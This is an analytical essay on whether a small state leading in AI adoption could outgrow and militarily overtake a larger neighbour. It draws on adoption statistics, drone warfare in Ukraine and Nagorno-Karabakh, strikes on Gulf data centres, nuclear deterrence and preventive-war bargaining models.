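Government policy is the most likely explanation for differences in adoption that income doesn't explain. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes the leading countries' success to early investment in digital infrastructure, training and the use of AI in government. The Emirates plan to train 80,000 federal employees and to have AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, deliver half of federal services within two years. Schools there teach AI from kindergarten. A small state can probably carry out a programme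 like this sooner than a large one, but Microsoft also lists larger countries, such as France and Spain, among the early investors.

### Use and output

There is no clear evidence yet that high AI use has raised output. In March 2026 Jerome Powell, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, said that American productivity had begun to rise four or five years earlier for reasons other than generative AI, and that "we haven't really started to see the effects" of the technology. The Council on Foreign Relations article draws a similar conclusion from the European and Stanford surveys, in which more firms report using AI but productivity gains are still mostly hoped for.

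Software is the clearest exception. Developers uploaded code changes to GitHub, the main site for sharing software, 78 per cent more often in early 2026 than a year earlier. In Japan the increase was 129 per cent, although only 22.5 per cent of working-age Japanese used AI. These figures measure activity and can't be converted into output, because an upload may contain a useful program, a small correction or an abandoned experiment.

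Much of the AI use that the rankings count would not raise output soon. The most common use of Claude in Uruguay is schoolwork, at 7.7 per cent of conversations. According to Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica*, people in richer countries are more likely than the world average to ask Microsoft's Copilot for information, advice and help with shopping. These uses may save time or teach people something, but help with shopping doesn't increase what a country produces.

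Workers may also lack the skills to use AI well. Goron reports in *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption* that 63 per cent of workers in Ireland, the highest-ranked European country, use AI at work, but only 40 per cent say they have had enough training or guidance. In the European Central Bank's survey, firms mentioned a lack of AI skills more than any other obstacle. Both results fit Ding's emphasis on skills.

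Estimates of AI's future productivity gains differ by more than any gap in use between countries could produce. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent in total over ten years. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Neither estimate compares countries, and no study from 2026 appears to show that a country has grown faster because more of its people use AI.

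Anthropic's economists have since modelled what AI might do to the American economy by 2030, in work presented in Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*. They describe their results as scenarios and not forecasts. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026) gives the figures for three of them:

- In the modest scenario, AI affects a fifth of tasks and people use it on a fifth of the occasions when it could help. Output in 2030 is 1.6 per cent higher than without AI.
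- In the substantial scenario, AI does three quarters of its work without human help, and output is 8.3 per cent higher.
- In the extreme scenario, AI automates about half of all cognitive work. Output is 32.4 per cent higher, and the economy is growing at an annual rate of 15.4 per cent in 2030.

The gains depend heavily on how completely AI takes over tasks, which neither Microsoft's nor Anthropic's national rankings measure.

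### Political and regulatory delay

Politics can slow AI adoption in large states. In the United States, worries about living costs, jobs and the environment have led some state governments, under both parties, to resist new data centres. In July 2026, people across the country demonstrated against them. But this resistance delays construction more than AI use, because an office in Ohio can use a model that runs in Virginia or Norway. The American rate of AI use rose from 26.3 to 33 per cent during the dispute.

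Italy's use of AI was itself delayed in spring 2023, when ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks after the data-protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. An interruption this short would matter little even in a very fast transition. If a neighbour grew at 15.4 per cent a year while Italy grew at 2 per cent, the neighbour would gain about 1 per cent on Italy in four weeks.

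Inattention could delay a state much longer. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* describes a Biden administration rule that sorted countries into three tiers and limited the advanced chips that the lower two could import. India was in the second tier, which threatened its plans to build computing capacity, yet its leaders made no serious public attempt to change the rule. The Emirates negotiated with Washington, and the Trump administration withdrew the rule, in Leicht's view largely to allow an export deal with them.

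The small state acted faster than the large one here, but Leicht presents the Emirates as an exception. He thinks most advanced economies without a strong position in AI underestimate how quickly it is progressing. The group he describes is roughly the G20 countries other than the United States and China, so his view is little evidence of whether small states in general follow AI more closely.

Small states can delay too. Singapore paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 until early 2022 because they used so much of its limited land and electricity. Many developers built instead in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. Singapore still became the world's second-highest user of AI, because its firms could rent computing from elsewhere. The pause would have been much more serious in an economy that grew by adding machines at home. If it had held Singapore to 2 per cent annual growth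 for three years while Malaysia grew at 15.4 per cent a year, Malaysia's economy would have grown by about 45 per cent relative to Singapore's.

### Whether the gaps are large enough

Dividing the gap in use between two countries by the lagging country's recent annual growth gives a rough time lag. Saudi Arabia's rate rose by 7.7 percentage points in about a year and is now 41.9 points below the Emirates'. At that pace, it would take 5.4 years to reach the Emirates' present level. The same calculation puts Germany about six months behind Austria and Indonesia 16 years behind Singapore. It probably overstates the lag for the countries furthest behind, because adoption usually speeds up once a technology becomes common.

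The next table compares these lags with the head start the smaller state would need if it grew at 15.4 per cent a year, the rate at the end of Anthropic's extreme scenario, while its neighbour grew at 2 per cent. The size ratios are approximate and based on total output in 2025 at market exchange rates.

| Smaller and larger neighbour | Larger economy divided by smaller | Lag in AI use (years) | Head start needed (years) |
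|---|---|---|---|
| Austria and Germany | 9 | 0.5 | 18 |
| Netherlands and Germany | 3.8 | 2 | 11 |
| Emirates and Saudi Arabia | 2.2 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| Singapore and Indonesia | 2.5 | 16 | 7.4 |

Between rich neighbours, the current gaps in AI use are far too small for the smaller state to overtake the larger one. Austria would need a head start more than 30 times as long as its current lead. The United Arab Emirates' lead over Saudi Arabia is almost long enough, and Singapore's lead over Indonesia is easily long enough.

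Those two results assume that a lag in chatbot use equals the lag in the start of fast growth, and there is little reason to think it does. Saudi Arabia could automate its oil industry and ministries before 73 per cent of its adults use AI. Indonesia's lag is more plausibly a sign of slower automation, because low wages and weaker infrastructure would hold back both chatbot use and automation. At purchasing power parity, Indonesia's economy is also about five times the size of Singapore's, which raises Singapore's required head start to about 13 years.

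With slower growth, even these smaller states would not realistically overtake their neighbours. If AI added 1.8 percentage points a year to growth in the Emirates and nothing in Saudi Arabia, the Emirates would need a head start of about 45 years. In Anthropic's substantial scenario, a smaller state that received the whole gain while its neighbour received none could overtake it by 2030 only if the neighbour's economy were less than 8.3 per cent larger. The limit would be 32.4 per cent in the extreme scenario, which is still too low for the Emirates because Saudi Arabia's economy is more than twice as large.

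Singapore, with about a sixth of Malaysia's population, has overtaken it in total output at market exchange rates, though Malaysia is still ahead at purchasing power parity. Singapore moved ahead on the market-rate measure before generative AI existed, through decades of faster growth in output per person.

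## Whether an economic or technical lead becomes military strength

A smaller state that passes its neighbour in total output can afford a stronger armed force, but it doesn't have one yet. It must spend the money on defence, make or buy the weapons, train units, work out how to fight with its new weapons, and replace its losses for as long as a war lasts. It can fail at any of these steps.

Kokotajlo thinks a big enough technical lead would be decisive. In his exchange with Davidson, he guessed that over the past century a 20-year lead in military technology, or perhaps a 40-year one, would have let a small country like Israel beat a large one like the United States. If AI made progress a hundred times faster, a six-month lead would equal a 50-year lead at the old pace. But he was comparing weapons already in use, and a lead in AI research at first produces only better designs for weapons,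 which Israel would have to build and learn to use within the same six months.

### From output to armed force

Funding is the easiest step in turning a lead into military strength. A smaller state can outspend its neighbour on defence without overtaking it in output. In the invented pair with outputs of 0.8 and 1.2 trillion dollars, the smaller state would spend 40 billion dollars if it devoted 5 per cent of output to defence, while the larger would spend 36 billion at 3 per cent.

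Production takes longer, because weapons last for decades and a neighbour that used to be richer still has what it bought then. Suppose each state spends a share *m* of its output *Y* on equipment, and 5 per cent of its arsenal *S* wears out each year:

*S*(this year) = 0.95 × *S*(last year) + *m* × *Y*(this year)

Suppose a smaller state's neighbour starts with an economy five times as large and grows at 2 per cent a year. Both states spend the same share of output on military equipment, and both built up their arsenals over decades of 2 per cent growth. If the smaller state then grows at 30 per cent a year, it passes its neighbour in output after 6.6 years but in equipment only after about 12. If its output doubles every year, it passes its neighbour in output after 2.4 years and in equipment after a little over five.

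Rapid progress in weapons would shorten this delay by making the neighbour's older equipment worthless. In the extreme case, where only weapons bought in the current year are useful, the smaller state's arsenal overtakes its neighbour's as soon as its output does.

Fighter pilots take years to train, but small-drone operators take much less time. Russia has cut its drone operators' training from three months to two, according to Portal Obronny's *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń. Rosja planuje wyprodukować 7 mln dronów* (2026), a Polish report. Developing new ways of fighting can take longer than training new pilots, because armed forces often lack the organisational flexibility that Horowitz includes in adoption capacity.

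### Machines in place of soldiers

Autonomous weapons could help small states because the size of an army would no longer depend on population. If 1 per cent of the people serve, a state of 10 million has 100,000 soldiers and a neighbour of 60 million has 600,000. The smaller state can't raise another half a million soldiers, but it could buy half a million machines. It would also risk fewer lives, which matters more to a country with few young people.

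Cheap machines also reward whoever can make the most of them. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out in 1916 how much numbers matter when all the weapons on each side can fire at all those on the other. Each side's strength is then

*q* × *n*²

where *n* is the number of weapons and *q* is the effectiveness of each. A state with a third as many weapons as its neighbour needs each one to be nine times as effective. The formula fits robots that survive to fire again. A drone that blows up on its target can't, so strength in such drones is closer to *q* × *n*, and weapons three times as effective would be enough.

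This counter-argument favours the state with the larger industry, which is not always the more populous one. But a populous, poorer neighbour may be able to build the same drone for half the price.

### Ukraine and Russia

Russia has roughly four times as many people as Ukraine and an economy more than ten times as large at market exchange rates, but it has not conquered Ukraine after nearly five years of full-scale war. In October 2026 Russian forces lost 27 square kilometres more than they gained, their second monthly net loss in a row, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia breaks yearly troop losses record in Ukraine at 432,519 casualties* (2026).

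The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of November 25, 2026* (2026) puts Russia's losses at about 1.64 million people since February 2022. Ukraine has an interest in a high figure, but this one falls within an independent estimate of 1.4 to 2.1 million Russians killed or wounded, which *The Economist* produced with a statistical model, as reported in UA.News' *Russia's casualties in the war against Ukraine could reach 2.1 million soldiers* (2026).

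Ukraine does not publish its own losses. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research organisation, estimated them at 500,000 to 600,000 killed, wounded and missing by December 2025, and estimated Russia's losses at 2 to 2.5 times as many. Because Russia has about four times the population, Ukraine had still lost a share of its people 1.6 to 2 times as large as Russia's. Up to the end of 2025, machines had therefore not made up for Ukraine's smaller population. The ratio may have improved for Ukraine since then, as Russia's losses have been heaviest in 2026, but CSIS's estimate doesn't cover that year.

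Drones caused a significant part of Russia's losses in 2026, according to *The Economist*. Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament, says in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) that Russian assault groups once numbered dozens of men and now often consist of only a few. *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging* (Rushton, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian corps that also blames rigid Russian orders, because commanders with a deadline for taking a place can't call off a failing attack.

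Nobody outside the two governments knows which country makes more drones. For Ukraine, the estimates for 2026 include:

- 10 million a year, according to President Zelensky in Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*
- 8 to 9 million first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an on-board camera, according to Firsov
- 5 to 6 million, up from about 4 million in 2025, according to the independent analysts in TechRadar's *Ukraine says allied billions could unleash the largest drone production* (2026).

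The figures for Russia are even further apart, though both come from Ukrainian officials. Portal Obronny reports that Russia plans to make more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026. Ukrainian intelligence puts Russian output at only 1.2 to 1.8 million a year, according to TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* (2026). Ukraine's output ranges from about 70 per cent of Russia's to eight times as much, depending on which figures are used.

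Portal Obronny reports that Ukraine has a 1.3 to 1 advantage in strike drones on the battlefield, even though its economy is less than a tenth the size of Russia's. This lead is narrow, and Russia is trying to overcome it by mass production.

Ukraine can also raise its drone output quickly. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the ministry's procurement agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. Total production probably grew more slowly, since a government can also increase deliveries by buying a larger share of what factories already make.

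Most of these drones are not autonomous, and they need many people. For now, drones more often make soldiers deadlier than replace them. Russia plans to expand its drone forces from 101,000 to 165,500 troops by the end of 2026. A force that size would take nearly 1.7 per cent of the population of a state of 10 million.

Ground robots come closer to replacing soldiers. Zelensky said they carried out more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, and that in April robots and drones took a Russian position without infantry for the first time. He counted every mission as a life saved, which must be an exaggeration, because most soldiers sent on such missions would have survived. One captured position is very little evidence about whether machines can hold ground.

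Ukraine also had help paying for all this. It asked its allies for $60 billion in military support and investment for 2026, more than a quarter of its annual output, and the European Union approved loans of up to $104 billion. A rich small state could pay more of its own costs, but it would still struggle to fight for years if its neighbour could blockade its ports or its suppliers stopped selling it chips.

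So the war in Ukraine supports a limited version of the argument for small states. Cheap drones have helped Ukraine stop a much more populous country from advancing, as long as others paid much of the cost. Ukraine's drones can also do serious harm and have struck targets more than 2,000 kilometres inside Russia, but Ukraine has not been able to force Russia to leave.

### Azerbaijan and Armenia

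Azerbaijan's victory over Armenia in 2020 drew wide attention to drones, but Azerbaijan was the larger state. It had about 10 million people to Armenia's 3 million, and its economic output and military spending were each more than three times Armenia's. In 44 days of fighting, it recovered much of the territory in and around Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region of Azerbaijan that Armenian forces had held since the 1990s.

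Azerbaijan used Turkish TB2 drones, which fire missiles and return to base, and Israeli drones that crash into their targets. It also flew old biplanes over the front as decoys, so that Armenian air defences would fire at them and reveal their positions. Counts from photographs and videos put losses at about 250 tanks on the Armenian side and about 60 on Azerbaijan's.

The human losses were much less lopsided. About 3,800 soldiers died on the Armenian side and about 2,900 on Azerbaijan's, though relative to population Armenia's loss was more than four times as great. Azerbaijan still needed infantry, who climbed through the hills on foot to take Shusha, the town whose fall ended the war.

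Azerbaijan bought its weapons with oil money, and its own industry was not advanced enough to have invented them. Armenia could also have bought drones, but it had spent heavily on four Russian fighter jets, which it kept out of the war and for which it had no suitable missiles. A smaller state with better judgement might have lost more slowly or not at all. But drones in this war let a larger, richer country turn its financial advantage into a quick victory, so the case does not support the idea that they favour small states.

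A particular weapon can also give only a brief advantage. Ukraine had some success with the same TB2 early in Russia's invasion, but within months Russian air defences had made the drone too vulnerable to use much near the front. A head start in one type of weapon is therefore worth most to a state that can exploit it, or field a replacement, before its neighbour adapts.

### Few sites and little depth

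Unlike a large country, a small one can't retreat, move its factories or spread out what it needs to protect. All of Singapore is within range of rocket artillery in Malaysia or Indonesia, whereas Russia still has thousands of kilometres of territory beyond the reach of Ukraine's longest-range drones.

Data centres make this problem worse because they concentrate a lot of value in a few buildings. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 were the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Amazon had divided its Emirati computing into three zones so that if one failed, the others could take over. The drones knocked out two zones at once, and several of the country's main banks reported disruption.

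Amazon keeps such zones within 100 kilometres of one another so that data can travel quickly between them. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) adds that the buildings are hard to hide, and that their fences and guards are meant to stop intruders rather than missiles. Amazon told its customers to move their work to other regions. A small state could likewise keep its computing abroad, but would then depend on the host country.

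Repairs after an attack can take months. The sites were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Suppose a small state's output was on course to double within a year, and all that growth depended on computers like these. Losing them for six and a half months would leave its output about 30 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, a loss far greater than the cost of Iran's drones.

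Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it did work for the American military. A neighbour could give the same reason for attacking almost any large data centre in a state whose armed forces relied on AI. In July, TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported a further Iranian claim, this time of an attack with cruise missiles. Without independent confirmation, the claim is weak evidence.

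Small size has one military advantage, because a few air-defence batteries can cover the whole country. Russia cannot protect every refinery and arms factory, and Ukraine has exploited this. But a larger neighbour can launch more drones and missiles than a small state has interceptors. A small state with a lead in AI would do best to spend some of the gains on cheap interceptors and underground computers before it needs them.

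### The nuclear objection to Davidson

Davidson's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world deliberately leaves out military force. He suggests that a leader could dominate other countries through economic growth alone. In an exchange that Davidson posted under the essay, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, objected that nuclear weapons break the link between economic size and the ability to coerce.

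Before 1945, a country needed people and industry to defend itself from a stronger one. According to Winter-Levy, it now needs only a secure second strike, meaning the ability to do an attacker unacceptable damage with the nuclear weapons that survive the attack. He wrote that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country.

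Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this, but replied that such a large economic lead would also bring a huge technical lead, which at some point would probably let the leader remove its rivals' ability to strike back. He admitted that this was more speculative, because he was imagining technology near its physical limits and machines that doubled in number every month. Another reader added that a state with most of its industry in space could survive a nuclear attack on its territory.

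In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, considered how a state might remove a rival's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. It could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the links between the rival's leaders and their nuclear forces, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived. AI could help with each, for instance by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites to find submarines.

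They thought all three would remain extremely difficult. Seawater blocks radar, submarines are very quiet, and a defender can use decoys or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attack that missed one would fail. British submarines carry sealed orders from the prime minister in case London is destroyed. Above all, nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real targets, and few leaders would risk their country on an AI system's report that it had found every weapon.

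Lalwani and Winter-Levy's argument depends on the defender having time to respond. If AI improved faster than states could adapt, a rival's weapons might be exposed for a while, as some Soviet submarines were to American tracking between the 1960s and the 1980s. They agreed that a very fast transition would make such periods more dangerous. Other states would see a rival filling the ocean with sensors, but they might not notice that it had become much better at interpreting the data it already collected. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, likewise argues that a large AI lead could upset the present balance.

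Winter-Levy's objection is stronger for the early years of a transition, when a leader has better software but mostly the same submarines, satellites and missiles as before. Davidson's reply becomes more plausible once the leader has rebuilt its industry and its rivals have not. Both men were discussing great powers, but a smaller state with an AI lead would find a large neighbour's arsenal especially hard to destroy, because the neighbour has more land and often more sea to hide it in.

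### Neighbours with and without nuclear weapons

If neither neighbour has nuclear weapons, as with Singapore and Malaysia or the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, a lead in conventional forces can decide a war outright. Only allies and the expected losses from a war limit what the stronger side can demand. A state that fell behind might threaten to build nuclear weapons. *Leveraging Latency* (Volpe, 2023) finds that some states have used this threat to win concessions from superpowers, but that it has failed for many others. The threat could also provoke a preventive war.

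If only the larger neighbour has nuclear weapons, the smaller state could overtake it economically and still be unable to threaten its survival. It could still carry out more limited attacks. Ukraine has struck deep inside Russia and briefly held some Russian territory, and Russia has not used a nuclear weapon. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) explain this kind of restraint by arguing that a nuclear threat is believable only when something vital is at stake. However, they were writing about wars in third countries, where they expect the side with better conventional forces to win, with or without AGI.

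A smaller state that has nuclear weapons when its larger neighbour has none doesn't need to overtake that neighbour to be safe from conquest. North Korea has half as many people as South Korea and a tiny fraction of its output, yet the South can't use its wealth to impose terms on the North. A small nuclear state that also led in AI would be in a much stronger position, because it could grow with less fear of invasion. Its data centres would still be vulnerable to drones, because few people would believe a threat to launch a nuclear strike over the loss of a building.

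When both neighbours have nuclear weapons, resolve matters more than size. A London School of Economics article describes research by Lauren Sukin and colleagues in which weaker nuclear states could consistently deter stronger ones. Overtaking a neighbour in output would then change less than you would expect from the output figures, though it would still help in smaller clashes. In May 2025 India and Pakistan, whose economy is about a tenth the size of India's, attacked each other with drones, missiles and aircraft for four days and then stopped.

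The smaller nuclear state in such a pair is most at risk if Davidson is right. It usually has fewer warheads than its neighbour, fewer roads to move them on and few or no submarines, so a neighbour with much better AI would have less to find. Goldstein and Salib expect threatened states to respond by letting more people order a launch, or by building systems that launch automatically. Either would make the arsenal harder to disable and an accidental nuclear war more likely.

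## Whether the larger neighbour would allow it

The head-start arithmetic assumes that the larger neighbour does not respond as the smaller state grows. If the larger neighbour's government expected to be overtaken, it could attack the smaller state, obstruct its growth or hurry to adopt AI itself.

### Why a promise may not be enough

War harms both sides, so two governments that agreed on who would probably win could both do better by settling on terms close to the expected outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies his article to AI, summarises his two main answers. States have reason to misrepresent what they know about their own strength and resolve, and they may be unable to commit themselves to a bargain. Fearon did not think the lack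 of a world government was a sufficient explanation.

The second answer is known as the commitment problem. Nobody can hold a rising state to a promise not to use its strength against its neighbour once it is strong. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains how this leads to war. While the rising state is still weaker, it has to buy off its neighbour, partly with promises about the future. If power shifts far enough and fast enough, the rising state is certain to want to break those promises. The neighbour foresees this and fights "while it still has the chance".

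Suppose that two neighbours dispute a gas field worth 1 in each of two periods. War now would settle who gets the field in both periods and would cost each side 0.1 a period. The larger state has a 0.8 chance of winning, so on average war brings it

2 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 1.4

To keep the peace, the smaller state can give up the whole field, worth 1, in the first period. In the second period, it only has to offer what the larger state could then get by fighting. If the larger state's chance of winning will have fallen to 0.3 by then, that amount is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The larger state would then get at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 from peace, which is less than it would get by fighting now, so it attacks. If its chance will fall only to 0.6, it can get up to 1.5 from peace, so it does not attack.

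This war leaves both states worse off than a peaceful split could. Dividing the field 0.7 to 0.3 in each period would give the larger state the same 1.4 as war, and the smaller one 0.6 instead of 0.2. But the smaller state would no longer accept 0.3 in the second period, because it could then expect 0.6 from fighting.

These figures assume that the smaller state drives the hardest possible bargain once it is strong. If the two states instead evenly split the savings from avoiding a second-period war, the larger state would get 1.3 from peace, which is still too little.

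### Why speed matters more than the final shift

In the example, the larger state attacks if its chance of winning will fall by more than 0.3 between the two periods. War today is worth 0.7 a period to the larger state, and the smaller state can give it 1 by conceding everything, so the smaller state can offer at most 0.3 in compensation. If the decline is slower, the smaller state can make a new concession in each period.

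Now suppose that war would settle the dispute for ever, and that leaders value each period at four fifths of the one before. Attacking immediately is worth 3.5 to the larger state. If its chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.3 in a single period and stays there, peace is worth at most 1.8 to it, so it attacks. If the same fall takes ten periods, at 0.05 a period, peace is worth up to 3.6. The larger state then has no reason to attack, and the same calculation applies in every later period, even though its chance of winning still ends at 0.3.

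The growth rates that would let a small state overtake a larger neighbour quickly are also the ones most likely to provoke an attack. The danger is greater because military strength takes longer to build than output. If a smaller state's output doubled every year, it would overtake a neighbour that began with five times as much, but it would remain less well armed for more than two and a half years afterwards.

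A very weak state has less to bargain with. If the larger neighbour's present chance of winning is 0.95, the smaller state can compensate it for a fall in that chance of at most 0.15. A neighbour that is sure of winning today may therefore attack over a modest decline, unless the war would harm it much more than in the example.

Some concessions would also make the problem worse. *War as a Commitment Problem* applies the same reasoning to disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. If a larger neighbour demanded half of a small state's AI chips, the small state would be weaker in every later negotiation, so it might fight rather than hand them over. Czechoslovakia gave up its fortified borderlands to Germany in 1938 and could not defend the rest of the country six months later.

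### How likely a preventive attack is

Governments have sometimes reasoned that they should fight a rival before it grows stronger. Before the First World War, German generals wanted to fight Russia before it completed a rearmament programme due to finish around 1917, although historians disagree about how much this contributed to the war. Most recent work on preventive war over AI concerns the United States and China, so it would need adapting to apply to smaller neighbours.

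*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which RAND published in 2025, judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, his newsletter, quotes the four variables it used:

- what kind of shift in power a state expects
- how well different preventive measures would work
- what those measures would cost
- how far the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable

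The last variable makes war unlikely between many pairs of neighbours. German leaders don't expect a richer Netherlands to attack Germany or make extreme demands, so even a rapid Dutch rise would give them little reason to fight. Iran and the Emirates are a much more dangerous pair.

According to Clark, the danger of an attack is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first state to have it will keep its lead. The danger is lower if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because a state that is behind would expect to have time to catch up. He thinks advisers who believe in powerful AI face an awkward choice, since persuading leaders of its importance could make an attack more likely.

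Many leaders may not believe that a rival's AI programme threatens them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, because they have no concrete evidence of it and no experience in dealing with it. The paper also argues that destroying a rival's whole AI programme might be impossible, and that a government would hesitate to fight a nuclear-armed rival over something that looked harmless. But it notes that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and argues that a state might take the same risk if it could see a rival's AI improving itself.

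Some of these doubts protect small states less, because a programme housed in three or four data centres is easier to destroy than one spread across a continent, and most small states have no nuclear weapons. A larger neighbour's disbelief in AGI might protect them more, since a government that doesn't take AGI seriously is unlikely to worry about a small state that does.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, list three things that America's adversaries might doubt: that AI can give one state decisive superiority, that the United States is about to achieve it, and that Washington would use it to threaten their survival. Such doubts can determine whether a larger state attacks. In the two-period example, suppose the larger state thinks its chance of winning will either fall to 0.3 or stay at 0.8. If the smaller state will concede the whole field for now, attacking is better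 for the larger state only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that its chance will fall.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary published in Argentina, says uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially powerful. Uncertainty could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or close the danger is. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* is more pessimistic than RAND and describes a significant risk of war as AGI approaches, mainly because of the commitment problem. No past case resembles AGI closely enough to settle the disagreement, and both estimates are judgements about hypothetical situations.

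RAND judged an attack more likely if a state wanted to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than if it wanted to prevent a rival's. The smaller neighbour could be the state with the monopoly. In Davidson's growth model, a larger economy soon regains its advantage once it starts to use AGI. A small state with better weapons might therefore be tempted to attack while its lead lasted. But it would need a large military lead to take that risk, and its factories would have had little time to produce enough weapons.

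### Obstruction short of war

A larger neighbour has easier ways to slow a small state down, such as an embargo. Saudi Arabia, with about twelve times Qatar's population, closed Qatar's only land border in June 2017. The Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt joined the embargo and closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft. The four states demanded, among other things, that Qatar shut the broadcaster Al Jazeera and a Turkish military base. Qatar refused. It brought in food through Turkey, Iran and Oman, drew on its large financial reserves and kept exporting gas by sea. The border reopened in January 2021 with the broadcaster and the base still in place.

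Qatar's success depended on open sea lanes, money and friendly states. A naval blockade would have been much harder to survive, but it is an act of war and would have interrupted gas supplies to powerful customers. A small state building an AI economy would have some of the same advantages, but it would be more vulnerable in one respect, because it would need transformers, turbines and fuel, which are too heavy to bring in by air as AI chips can be.

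Pressure on suppliers could do more damage than a closed border. In 2021 Lithuania allowed Taiwan to open an office under its own name, and China stopped clearing Lithuanian goods through customs. Lithuania sold little to China directly, so China also pressed international companies to stop using Lithuanian parts. The two countries are not neighbours, but a large state with an important market could use the same method against a small state next door. If it persuaded a chip supplier to stop deliveries for a year, the small state's share of world compute would fall by more than half at the growth rate Europe 2031 estimates.

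Companies might also act for their own reasons. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that technology firms could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over tax or regulation. A small state that relied on one American company would have to satisfy that company as well as its neighbour and Washington.

Sabotage is harder to trace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the threat of sabotage by rivals is meant to discourage any state from making an aggressive bid for AI dominance. The idea comes from nuclear deterrence between great powers. A small state might be able to retaliate through hacking, but its larger neighbour would probably have more data centres to fall back on.

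*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues against relying on threats of this kind and favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND points out that sabotage can be hard to deter, because a state can't easily threaten retaliation for a cyberattack or an assassination if it may never learn who was responsible.

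Sabotage only delays a small state's growth, though. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. A small state that doubled its output every year would overtake a neighbour with five times its output in about 2.4 years. If sabotage stopped the small state's growth for six months, overtaking would take about 2.9 years. The delay mainly helps a neighbour that uses it to adopt AI.

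### Adopting in response

Most larger states would do better to adopt AI than to obstruct a smaller neighbour's progress with it. Adoption makes them richer and gives them less reason to fight. In the two-period example, peace becomes the better choice if the larger state can keep its later chance of winning at 0.6 by adopting the technology, instead of letting it fall to 0.3. Anything that helps know-how cross borders therefore makes both overtaking and preventive war less likely.

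The incentive to adopt AI is very strong in a fast transition. According to the introduction to 80,000 Hours' interview with Shulman, a country that delays could face rivals with economies 10, 100 and then 1,000 times as large as its own. If a small state doubled its output every year, its larger neighbour would see that adoption works. Domestic political opposition might still delay adoption in the larger country, but a few years of visible success next door would weaken that opposition.

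Waiting can even have some value for the larger neighbour. RAND (2026), in a paper on competition and AI accidents, argues that a country's gains from AI depend on what remains after accidents, misuse and social disruption. A larger neighbour that adopted AI later but more carefully might keep more of the benefit. Waiting would help it most if the smaller state had a serious accident, and much less if the smaller state pulled far ahead during the two or three years of delay.

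### What could protect the smaller state

An ally can remove the larger state's reason to attack, however weak that state will be later. Suppose that in the two-period example an alliance cuts the larger state's present chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.5. War is then worth only 0.8 to the larger state, less than the 1 that the smaller state can concede in the first period.

Relying on an ally works only if the larger state believes that the ally will fight. The great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839, but Germany invaded in 1914, and Britain's entry into the war did not save most of Belgium from four years of occupation. In 1994 Ukraine received written assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia when it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. The United States and Britain had not promised to send troops and did not send them when Russia invaded.

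An ally also gains influence over the state it protects. Negele and colleagues describe a Europe that relies on the United States for security guarantees, energy supplies and digital infrastructure, while disputes over trade, security and technology have strained relations between them. A protector might insist that a small state buy the protector's AI, share its own discoveries or slow down. Close ties can also attract attacks. Iran said it had struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain because of the centre's military work.

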